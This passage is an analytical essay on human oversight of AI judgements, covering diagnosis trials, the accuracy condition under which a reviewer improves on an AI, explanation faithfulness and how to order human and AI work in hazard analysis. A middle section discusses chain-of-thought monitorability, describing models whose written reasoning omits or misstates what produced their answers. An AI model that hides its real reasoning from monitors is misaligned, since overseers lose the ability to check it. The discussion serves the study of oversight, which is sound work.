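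A later trial supports the idea that access was part of the physicians' problem. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) built a version of GPT-4 that assessed the full case itself and set out where it agreed and disagreed with the physician. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be chance, against 75% with conventional resources. When physicians answered first and then saw the AI's view, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI alone scored 87% in the paper's results and 90% in its abstract, and physicians working with it did not score significantly lower. They did much better than in the first trial, but still did not measurably improve on the AI's score.

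GPT-4 has also helped physicians choose treatments and follow-up, decisions that leave more room for disagreement than a diagnosis does. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians, those who used GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those who didn't.

Pooling such trials does not help much yet. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025, and clinicians working with a model did not consistently beat the model alone. Two studies measured accuracy, and their combined results are compatible with anything from a large fall to a very large gain. On combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, clinicians with a model did about five points better, but the predicted range for a new setting runs from 32 points worse to 41 points better. Where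 models helped write clinical documents, quality improved, but about 26% to 36% of the documents contained factual errors.

### Will physicians drag the AI down?

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026), published in the medical journal JAMA in August, takes the argument much further, claiming that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, a physician who is there to correct its errors will probably make care worse. Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House adviser on health policy, wrote it with three others, including the investor Vinod Khosla. They think medicine is close to that point in five kinds of mental work: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

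Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of the 302 cases they reviewed. It also reports that a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, though the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a trial with diabetic patients, patients reached the best insulin dose in a median of 15 days when a voice-based AI adjusted it, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

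This is good evidence that AI can do better than an unaided physician, and the gap on such tasks has probably grown as models have improved. It doesn't show whether adding a physician makes the AI's results worse. For that claim, the essay relies on the 2024 meta-analysis and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. The meta-analysis found that adding a human made results worse where the AI was better than the human. The review found only that physicians with AI did not outperform the AI alone, so they may have done about as well.

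The essay gives two reasons why physicians might do harm. Experts tend to distrust an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and they lose skill as they rely on AI. It also compares medicine with chess, where AI alone had overtaken the best teams of humans and computers by 2017, though in chess everyone can see who won. Most of the medical evidence comes from simulated cases, as the authors note. Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, which his co-author Neal Khosla runs, so two of the four authors would gain if their view prevailed. That is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but not to dismiss it.

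The replies have mostly relied on arguments other than accuracy. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them. He may be right about what patients want, but their preferences might change if they knew that the physician was making the treatment worse. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji urges caution based on medicine's long experience with improving the quality of care.

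### How good does the reviewer have to be?

A physician who is worse than the AI can still improve on its judgement if she overrules it in the right cases, so the AI being better is not enough to establish the essay's conclusion. A little algebra, not taken from the studies above, gives the exact condition under which she helps.

Suppose the AI is right with probability p. When it is right, the reviewer keeps its answer with probability k. When it is wrong, she replaces its answer with the right one with probability r. The pair is then right with probability

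pk + (1 − p)r

Compared with the AI alone, the reviewer gains (1 − p)r from the mistakes she repairs and loses p(1 − k) from the right answers she spoils. The gain is larger than the loss only if

r / (1 − k) > p / (1 − p)

The left side is her chance of correcting a wrong answer divided by her chance of making a right one wrong. The right side is the odds that the AI is right, which rise from about 2.3 when it is right 70% of the time to 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%.

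Suppose an engineer keeps 97% of the AI's correct findings and fixes 20% of its wrong ones. If the AI is right about 700 of 1,000 hazard analyses, she fixes 60 mistakes and introduces 21, which raises the share of correct findings from 70% to 73.9%. If the AI is right about 900, she fixes 20 mistakes and introduces 27, which lowers the share from 90% to 89.3%. At these rates, her review lowers the share of correct findings once the AI's accuracy exceeds about 87%.

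The mammogram study provides all three numbers. The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 test mammograms, so p is 70%. The radiologists' results with right and wrong suggestions serve as k and r.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right (k) | Right when it was wrong (r) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
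| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% |

Only the very experienced scored above the 70% they would have got by copying every suggestion, and only slightly. Besides the low scores with wrong suggestions, all three groups lost a lot of accuracy by departing from right ones. If the very experienced had kept the same habits with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would have scored 78.6%. But they might well have deferred to such an AI more often, and some of their departures may have been by a single category that made little difference to the patient.

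The AI was 73% accurate on both the bird and hotel review tasks. People reached 90% on the birds, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes, and more if they also changed any of its right answers. On the hotel reviews, which people had to classify as either fake or genuine, they scored 69%. Someone who overruled the AI at random about 9% of the time would have scored the same. People may have used some skill in deciding when to overrule it, but random overruling could also explain their score.

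The formula also suggests that warnings about automation bias can backfire. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, raising k by a percentage point improves the pair's score nine times as much as raising r by a point. Suppose training in scepticism leads the engineer to repair 30% of the AI's mistakes instead of 20%, but also to keep only 95% of its right findings instead of 97%. The pair's score falls from 89.3% to 88.5%. She needs to tell the AI's right findings from its wrong ones, which general suspicion does not teach her to do.

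Both k and r will also change over time. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy in which doctors' unaided detection rate for precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine. The study made a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the fall, but if reviewing an AI does erode skill, r will decline over the years. A better AI may also make only the mistakes that people find hardest to catch, which would lower r, or it may make strange mistakes that any engineer would spot, which could raise it. A company has to measure these changes, and this takes longer with a better AI because there are fewer mistakes to catch. An AI that is right 98% of the time makes only 20 mistakes in 1,000 files, which is one reason to plant extra mistakes and see how many the engineer catches.

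The condition treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they rarely are. If each mistake that the engineer repairs would have done ten times as much harm as each one that she makes, her 20 repairs prevent as much harm as 200 of her own mistakes would cause, and she made only 27. That could be the case if she mostly stops dangerous pumps and occasionally delays safe ones. Her own mistakes could also be the more harmful ones, for instance if she mostly approves pumps that the AI had rightly rejected. So a study that reports only an average score, as most of those above do, can't show whether a reviewer is worth having in safety work.

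### Why accuracy does not settle accountability

If the manufacturer does the measuring, counts all mistakes as equal and finds that the engineer lowers the score from 90% to 89.3%, it might still keep her. The company would accept seven extra mistakes in 1,000 files in exchange for having someone consider each analysis and be able to explain why she accepted it. Patients might find that trade-off reasonable or outrageous, and no formula can determine which view is right.

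A good score is equally poor evidence that anyone is answerable. An engineer who signs whatever the AI recommends has a k of 100% and an r of zero, so the pair is exactly as accurate as the AI alone. If the AI is very good, she might score higher than a conscientious colleague who sometimes overrules it. Yet she would have to answer for mistakes she never tried to catch. A company that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to stop this and might reward it.

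Holding people accountable may change how well they review. Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that automation bias may decrease when users feel accountable for their own decisions. That would raise r. But an engineer who fears blame might also reject sound findings that she would find hard to defend. That would lower k, and with a good AI, the fall in k matters more than the rise in r. The effect depends heavily on which mistakes the company punishes. An engineer who is blamed only for overruling the AI when it was right will soon stop overruling it.

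A hospital that fully accepted the JAMA essay's argument and removed the reviewer would still have to decide who is responsible when the AI makes a mistake about a patient. In its summary of the essay, epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, notes that regulation and liability assume a supervising human and that insurers have no category for care without a clinician.

Most of the mistakes that remain after human review may start with the AI. In the example where the AI is right 90% of the time, it and the engineer together get 107 files in 1,000 wrong, and she signs all 107. She introduces 27 of those mistakes by overruling correct findings, and it seems fair to ask her why. The AI makes the other 80, and she fails to catch them.

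## Can explanations let a reviewer check an AI's judgement?

The engineer might catch more of those 80 mistakes if the AI gave reasons for its findings. Similarly, in medicine, the FDA wants developers to make the logic of their AI models transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

An explanation can help the reviewer find an error, give reasons to the person the judgement affects, or report what actually produced the output. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it does the last of these.

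Suppose an AI rejects a job applicant and explains that she has too little experience of managing projects. The recruiter checks her CV, finds that this is true and agrees with the rejection. But the AI would have accepted her if she had not taken three years off to raise a child. The explanation was accurate about her CV but not faithful, because the lack of experience did not cause the rejection. It also misled the applicant, who may spend two years managing projects and be rejected again. Some laws give people in her position a right to an explanation, but one that leaves out the career break is of little use to her.

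### How the explanations are made

Models that read images often come with heatmaps. To explain a pneumonia score for an X-ray, for example, software calculates how much the score would change if each part of the image changed slightly, then colours the parts that affect it most. A single map tends to be speckled, so a method called SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image with random noise added. Another method, LIME, hides patches of the image, records how the score changes and fits a simple formula to the results.

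Heatmaps are derived from the model's own behaviour, so there is some reason to think they are faithful to it. But they show which parts of an image affect the model's output, not what the model detected there. A bright patch over the lung could mean that the model detected fluid or the edge of a dressing. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a guide to judging explainable AI (XAI), also warns that a model's correct and incorrect predictions may depend on largely the same features. The heatmap for a wrong diagnosis can therefore look like the heatmap for a right one.

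An LLM writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, one word or part of a word at a time, and each has to fit what came before. If the engineer asks an LLM why it found a hazard analysis adequate, it produces reasons that fit that finding, but nothing guarantees that they match the calculation that led to it.

The model can also write its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call chain of thought. The written steps become part of the text from which the model produces its answer, so they can influence it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes two ways of getting a model to do this. A user can prompt an ordinary model to think aloud, but that text is under pressure to look good to readers, like the rest of the model's output. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in text before answering, which makes them more likely to rely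 on the written steps, especially when a problem is too long to solve without writing anything down. The model may still leave out something that affected its answer, or include steps that didn't.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined this using grade-school mathematics, where a program can check each step. Correct answers often came with invalid steps, especially on harder problems, even though nobody was monitoring the models or giving them a reason to hide anything. A model that regularly gives the right answer after wrong steps must be reaching it partly in some way the steps don't show.

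*Monitoring Monitorability* found that written reasoning generally reveals what the most advanced models are doing, though not perfectly, and that longer reasoning typically reveals more. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that makes written reasoning more informative. But models are getting better at solving problems without visible reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues attribute this to better initial training and some changes in model design, and expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

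### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

A reviewer can find an error in an AI's judgement even if the explanation isn't faithful to how the AI reached it. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone came up with it, and a radiologist can look for the shadow that an AI cites as evidence of a tumour, whether or not the shadow influenced the AI.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested which format helps most. They recruited 101 US radiologists, who had nearly 14 years of medical experience on average, and showed each of them the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case consisted of a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. A control group worked without AI. The other three groups saw advice from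 GPT-4, including any mistakes it had made:

- One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- Another saw a differential diagnosis, which here meant the five likeliest diagnoses in order.
- The last group saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

The table shows how accurate GPT-4 was in each format and how the radiologists responded. Radiologists "followed" the AI if their diagnosis matched the AI's diagnosis, or the first diagnosis on its list. The ranges are there because Spitzer and colleagues reported separate figures for correct and incorrect explanations.

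| Format | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% (first on the list), 80% (anywhere on it) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly more than chance, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 19 points. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists tell good advice from bad. This looks right when the reasoning is compared with the list, because radiologists who saw the list followed 63% to 80% of the wrong diagnoses, while those who saw the reasoning followed 30%.

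But the radiologists who saw a single diagnosis resisted wrong advice just as well, though they had hardly any explanation to read. The reasoning seems to have made radiologists more likely to accept right diagnoses without helping them reject wrong ones. They also accepted right diagnoses about as often when the reasoning was wrong (94%) as when it was sound (91%), so they don't seem to have checked the argument carefully. Perhaps they recognised the diagnosis from the images and paid little attention to the steps.

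The list may have done harm by seeming complete. Spitzer and colleagues cite 1970s research on fault trees, which are branching diagrams of the ways something can fail. People shown a diagram with many branches tend not to notice that some are missing. An AI's list of possible gaps in a hazard analysis could have the same effect on a safety engineer.

The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also got better advice, which may more simply explain part of the 12.2-point gain. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. With only 20 cases, one more correct diagnosis from GPT-4 can add up to five points to a radiologist's score, and the two groups were 7.2 points apart.

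When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better. When they kept only the cases in which the AI was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the advantage disappeared. Radiologists then scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with a single diagnosis, compared with 77.6% in the control group. They point out that this second method excludes the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference. The scores are also so high that the AI must have been right in most of the remaining cases, so they are weak evidence on whether reasoning helps people catch mistakes.

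GPT-4 alone scored 80%, which was better than every group of radiologists. The step-by-step group followed at least 90.8% of its right diagnoses, which would give them a score of almost 73% without any corrections. They rejected 70% of its wrong diagnoses, but since they still scored below 80% overall, they can have replaced at most about 37% of the wrong diagnoses with right ones. A doctor has to find the right diagnosis eventually, whereas a safety engineer who suspects that a hazard analysis is inadequate can send it back without knowing exactly how to fix it. Explanations that merely raise doubts may therefore be more useful to the engineer.

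### Heatmaps and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations could warn clinicians about a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, they read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Of the participants, 231 saw only an AI model's predictions, and the other 226 also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays.

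Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The researchers also trained some models to be biased, for instance to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy, even when the heatmaps highlighted something irrelevant, such as the low bone density of older patients.

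A heatmap like that is reasonably faithful, because the model had learned to respond to signs of age and the heatmap showed one of them, bone density. Any doctor knows that bone density is not a symptom of pneumonia, but she also has to realise that a bright patch over a bone means the model used the bone, not that the map is a little blurred. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating.

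The experiments by Spitzer and Jabbour differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but they show that an explanation's faithfulness to the model and its usefulness to a reviewer don't always go together. In Spitzer's experiment, radiologists did better with GPT-4's written reasoning, even though it may have had little to do with how GPT-4 reached its diagnoses. The heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment revealed a real fault in the model, but clinicians missed it.

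Heatmaps may not help much when the model works well either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a SmoothGrad heatmap. The last increase could easily be due to chance. Another study in the review compared heatmaps and similar explanations with counterfactual ones, which show what would have to be different for the model to change its answer. The 118 non-experts who took part understood the counterfactual explanations better, trusted them more and were more satisfied with them. This is promising for the rejected job applicant, who wants to know what would have changed the result, but it is weak evidence that a reviewer would catch more errors. Spitzer's radiologists found all three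 formats about equally helpful, even though the list went with the most misplaced trust.

Faithful explanations may be more useful to people who examine a model across many cases. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and relied partly on whether a priest had visited. The visit may well predict death, since families call a priest when a patient is dying, but the predictions could go wrong in a hospital with different visiting habits. Someone who lists the model's strongest predictors before the hospital buys it would probably notice that it relies on priest visits, while a doctor who sees one patient's risk score might never notice.

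An accurate statement of the model's uncertainty might help the doctor more than a heatmap. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes a model that rates a bone marrow cell as 52% likely to be one type and 48% likely to be another. If the software reports only the likelier type, the doctor can't tell how close the decision was, and a cancer diagnosis may depend on it. The percentages help only if the model is calibrated, which means, for example, that it is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. Checking this requires many cases with known answers, which hazard analyses rarely provide.

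### Pointers to evidence

An AI can also point the reviewer to evidence that exists independently of its own explanation. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that LLMs produce "source-linked safety items" for medical devices. Each item states a possible finding and any assumptions behind it, links to the supporting documents, and records the reviewer's decision.

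Their example concerns an infusion pump whose manufacturer has changed the software that detects a blocked line and sounds an alarm. The LLM suggests that a late alarm could leave a patient with too little of the drug before staff respond. The item links this to the alarm-timing requirement, an earlier analysis of blocked lines, a test of alarm delay and a complaint about a slow alarm. The stated reason is that the new detection threshold may delay the alarm when the drug flows slowly, and the stated assumption is that staff rely on the alarm to notice a blockage. The item also flags that the low-flow case needs checking and that the finding may duplicate an existing one. The reviewer merges it with the existing finding and notes that the change in timing adds a new cause.

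An engineer can check all of this without knowing why the LLM raised the matter. She can open the requirement, confirm that it is the current version and read the complaint. If she is still unsure, she can block the line of a slowly running pump and time how long the alarm takes to sound. The test result would be just as valid if the LLM had made the suggestion by accident.

Links can also mislead, because a document may exist without supporting the statement that cites it, and four links look reassuring even to someone who opens none of them. Gangopadhyay and colleagues want experts to rate whether each source directly supports, partly supports, does not support or contradicts its statement. They have not yet evaluated their proposal, so nobody knows whether engineers with links catch more mistakes than engineers who read a well-written rationale. A company could find out by planting links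 to documents that don't support the finding and counting how many its engineers notice.

Links are least useful when the AI has missed something. If it overlooks the danger of mounting a pump too high, it produces no finding about pump height and no link for the engineer to follow. The company could reduce this problem by starting from a list of known causes, such as the one in the FDA's guidance, which would include pump height. For each cause, the AI would have to give the engineer a link to the page where the hazard analysis deals with it, or leave a visible blank. The AI and the engineer could still miss a danger that nobody had listed before.

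### What a signature can truthfully say

When an AI recommends approving a hazard analysis and nobody knows why, the engineer reviewing it can still certify what she did, such as which sections she read, which links she opened and which test results she checked. If she examined the analysis closely enough to form a view, she can also certify that she finds it adequate and give her reasons. Reasons that came from the AI are still hers if she has checked them and would change her mind if they turned out to be false. Not knowing what caused the AI's recommendation is then no more of a problem than not knowing what gave a colleague a good hunch.

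A reviewer cannot certify that an AI recommended approval for the reasons it gave. A recruiter who copies an AI's explanation into a rejection letter makes the mistake of presenting it as the actual reason for the rejection, and the applicant cannot discover the mistake. If the recruiter made the judgement herself, she should give the reasons that persuaded her. If the AI made it, she can report what the AI wrote, but she cannot say that this was why the applicant failed.

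An engineer who hasn't formed her own view can certify much less. She can say that she saw nothing wrong in the time she had and report how the AI performed in tests. Gitau argues that even a high score shows only that a model agrees on average with a particular consensus, on a particular sample and under particular conditions. Experts disagree about borderline bone marrow cells, so a model that matches their labels 94% of the time is not necessarily right about 94% of cells. It may also do badly on a rare cell type that matters most for treatment. An AI that is right about 90% of hazard analyses might be wrong about most pumps with a new delivery mechanism. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for doctors, recommends asking whether a tool's developers studied patients like one's own and what happens when the tool is wrong. An engineer who knows the answers to these questions for pumps can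 vouch for using the tool, which is different from vouching for the analysis in front of her.

The approval form could make the reviewer choose between "I have examined this analysis and find it adequate" and "I have seen no reason to reject the AI's recommendation". If she nearly always chose the second, the company would know that the AI was making the judgement.

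## How can the work be arranged to keep the reviewer's judgement independent?

An engineer who reads an AI's hazard analysis before doing her own may never learn what she would have found without it. A company can avoid this by changing the order of the work or by giving the AI a smaller part in it. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, built a mathematical model of four ways to divide a hazard analysis between engineers and an AI:

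- AI first: the AI drafts the analysis, and engineers review the draft and add what it missed.
- Independent: the engineers and the AI each analyse the product without seeing one another's work, and a lead analyst merges the results.
- Clerical: the engineers do all the safety reasoning, and the AI formats documents, fills in templates and looks up standards.
- Human first: an engineer completes her own analysis, then gives it to the AI and asks what she has missed.

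Siddique considers AI first the unexamined default in research on such tools, because it looks so efficient.

### How a draft narrows the search

Siddique calls what an engineer fails to consider because she started from the AI's draft the "competence shadow". Suppose the draft for a new pump lists hazards by component (motor, valve, battery and alarm). She will easily think of another way for the valve to stick. Mounting the pump too high is also a hazard, but it isn't a failure of any component, so nothing in the draft leads her to consider it. Siddique calls this effect scope framing.

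The draft also affects how she spends her time. Checking 200 existing rows has a definite end and visible progress, while a search for missing rows could go on forever. Siddique estimates that engineers give 60% to 70% of their effort to checking. If she finds a hazard the AI left out, she may doubt herself and drop it. A manager who has seen the AI produce a draft in minutes may also cut the time for the whole analysis, say from 40 hours to 24.

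Siddique multiplies the engineer's ability by a factor for each of these effects: 0.8 for framing, 0.3 for attention, 0.7 for self-doubt and 0.6 for lost time. Together, these factors reduce it to about a tenth. An engineer who would find 85% of a pump's safety issues on her own would therefore find fewer than 9% of the issues that the AI missed.

### The formulas

The model scores each arrangement by the share of the product's real safety issues that end up in the analysis. Let h be the share that one engineer finds alone, a the share that the AI finds alone, and n the number of engineers. Siddique sets h at 0.85 and a at 0.65, so the AI is clearly the weaker analyst. If s is the fraction of her ability that survives the AI's draft, the score for AI first is

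a + (1 − a)[1 − (1 − sh)^n]

Of 100 issues, the AI finds 65, and Siddique assumes that the engineer keeps them all. Working alone, the engineer would have found about 30 of the other 35. After reading the AI's draft, she finds only three of them, so the analysis contains 68 issues, 17 fewer than it would without the AI. Most of the drop in the score comes from the attention effect. Framing alone would leave the score at 0.89, and adding the attention effect lowers it to 0.72.

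In the independent arrangement nobody sees the AI's work during the analysis, so framing, misdirected attention and self-doubt disappear. The score is

1 − cb − (1 − c)(1 − h)^n(1 − a)

Here c is how strongly the analysts' misses are correlated (0.3) and b is the probability of a blind spot they all share (0.4). With three engineers the score is 0.88. Adding more engineers can't raise it, because 12% of issues lie in the shared blind spot.

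The clerical arrangement scores

h(1 − ed)

where e is the probability that work requiring safety judgement slips across to the AI (0.03) and d is the share of issues that such a slip affects (0.5). That gives 0.84, a little below the engineer alone, in exchange for time saved on paperwork. If slips become five times as common, the score falls to about 0.79.

For human first, the score is

h + (1 − h)u(1 − v)a

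The engineer keeps everything she found, and the AI adds some of what she missed. How much it adds depends on how many of its suggestions she accepts (u, 0.7) and how far her analysis narrows the AI's search (v, 0.3). The score is 0.90, the highest of the four.

### Do the numbers hold up?

Siddique chose these inputs to illustrate the model and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering, so a company can't use the scores to predict its own results. Some of the comparisons also have problems that better inputs would not fix.

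According to the paper, an engineer who reviews an AI's draft does at least as well as an engineer working alone once the AI finds 74% of issues. But the paper's formula, with the same inputs, gives about 84%. At that threshold, the AI has to be nearly as good as the engineer before its draft stops doing harm, whereas a somewhat better AI would be enough at 74%.

Independent analysis scores about 15 points higher than AI first when the number of engineers is the same. With one engineer in each arrangement, the scores are about 0.84 for independent analysis and 0.68 for AI first. With three in each, they are about 0.88 and 0.73. The headline gap of 20 points, which Siddique attributes entirely to the structure of the work, compares three engineers doing independent analysis with one working AI first.

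The formula has another fault. It gives a score of 0.84 for one engineer working separately from the AI, slightly below the 0.85 she scores without it. This is impossible, because the merged analysis contains everything she found. The error arises because the formula adds the shared blind spot to what was already supposed to be her total miss rate.

Lost time matters more. Siddique writes that time pressure also affects independent and human-first work, but includes it only in the AI-first formula. The table shows what happens if one engineer gets the same amount of time in every arrangement.

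| Arrangement | Published score | One engineer, full time | One engineer, 40% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 0.68 (one engineer, 40% less time) | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Independent | 0.88 (three engineers, full time) | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Clerical | 0.84 (one engineer, full time) | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Human first | 0.90 (one engineer, full time) | 0.90 | 0.67 |

If managers cut the schedule equally for human first and AI first, human first loses its whole advantage. Siddique expects a smaller cut for independent analysis, about 15%, because managers can see more easily why it takes time. That may be true, but it is a guess. The last column is probably too pessimistic because the formulas assume that 40% less time means 40% fewer issues found, whereas most engineers would find the obvious hazards in the first few hours. The same objection applies to the attention effect, which lowers the result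 for AI first the most.

The model also leaves out false alarms. An AI that listed every conceivable failure would score 100%, and the engineer would have to read thousands of rows to find the ones that matter.

The ranking depends on how strongly the draft narrows the engineer's search. If she kept more than about 67% of her ability, instead of Siddique's 10%, AI first would beat the engineer working alone. Above about 83%, it would also beat human first. Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers work under each arrangement, though such studies are hard to score because nobody has a complete list of a product's hazards. An outside assessor can't replace these studies by reading the finished documents, because a thorough analysis and a rubber-stamped draft can look identical.

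### Seeing the AI's answer first or second

A medical trial by Everett and colleagues compared the two orders more directly. In the published version, physicians who saw GPT-4's assessment first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who recorded their own answers first, although the two groups' overall scores did not clearly differ. Physicians who saw the AI's assessment first also took slightly less time per case (631 seconds against 688), but this difference could be chance.

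GPT-4 was the stronger party in the trial, which may be why this result seems to count against human first. If its 87% and the unaided physicians' 75% replace Siddique's figures for the AI and the engineer, with everything else unchanged, the formulas also put AI first slightly ahead, by 0.88 to 0.86. The comparison is loose because the trial awarded marks on a rubric rather than counting hazards. Still, it suggests that the best order depends on who is better at the task, since someone weaker than the AI has less to lose by starting from its answer.

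The trial also found that a model's judgement needs protecting from the reviewer's influence. Physicians who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, but GPT-4 had instructions to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. A physician who took that agreement as confirmation would have been relying partly on their own answers repeated back to them. A company can prevent this by giving the AI the product files but not the engineer's analysis, then comparing the two analyses.

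GPT-4's advice in that trial was mostly good. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, examined good and bad advice separately. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, trainee teachers at a Chinese university chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Some recorded an answer before seeing an AI's recommendation, while others saw the recommendation straight away. Both groups could then revise their answers. Half the recommendations contained a deliberate but plausible mistake.

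Judging first protected trainees from misleading advice without making them noticeably worse at using good advice. When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first got both the plan and the reason right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. They copied the misleading advice completely in 26% of cases, compared with 47% for the other group. When the advice was good, the two groups did about equally well, at 65.2% and 66.2%.

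But few companies would buy an AI that misleads its users half the time. If nine recommendations in ten were good, the same figures would give people who judge first an overall advantage of only 0.7 points. That could still be worthwhile in safety work, if the mistakes prevented are the dangerous ones, but judging first would be harder to justify for checking the wording of requirements.

### Making people think before they agree

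Committing to an answer first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person analyse the problem. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) mentions precursors in medicine and aviation, such as checklists and the "diagnostic time-out". Other versions make people wait for the AI's answer or consider why it might be wrong. In earlier research, people often found the versions that reduced over-reliance most to be frustrating or cumbersome. An engineer under deadline may therefore type "n/a" in the box meant for her own view.

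Techniques that force people to think do not always work either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such techniques failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard. It also cites five experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A company might therefore gain more by making evidence quick to check than by adding another mandatory box.

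*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested less demanding designs. People decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment they could ask for the AI's answer, and did so in about a quarter of cases. They followed the advice more often when they had asked for it, presumably because they were unsure. Their overall accuracy was no better than when the answer appeared immediately.

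In another experiment, people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They were right 93.2% of the time, marginally more often than the AI alone but not clearly more often than people who saw every AI answer immediately. When the AI was wrong and they were right, they usually kept their answer. But in about a quarter of the cases that the AI got wrong, people had made the same mistake, so they weren't shown the AI's answer and didn't recheck their own.

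An alert of this kind can't catch mistakes that the reviewer and the AI both make, and neither can independent analysis. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, collected pairs of different people whom commercial face-recognition systems had wrongly matched, and showed them to 801 untrained reviewers. The reviewers did not know what the systems had decided, so automation bias could not affect them. They caught some of the false matches, but fewer of those that the systems still made at a stricter security setting. The stricter setting removes the easier mistakes and leaves pairs of faces that people also find hard to tell apart.

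The four systems in that study were similarly accurate, yet reviewers caught one system's mistakes more easily than another's. A buyer who compares only accuracy would miss this difference. Given two equally accurate AIs, the pump company would do better with the one whose omissions its engineers are more likely to notice.

Shared mistakes reduce the benefit of independence but don't remove it. Kokje and colleagues cite earlier research in which combining the separate judgements of one trained facial examiner and an algorithm produced perfect accuracy. However, merging two hazard analyses is much harder than combining two similarity ratings, because somebody has to decide whether "late alarm" and "delayed occlusion warning" are the same finding.

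### When the AI has already done the work

Sometimes the reviewer can't go first, because the company bought the AI to do the task for her. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Looks Fine to Me*, with 36 people who used an AI agent to write short programs. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

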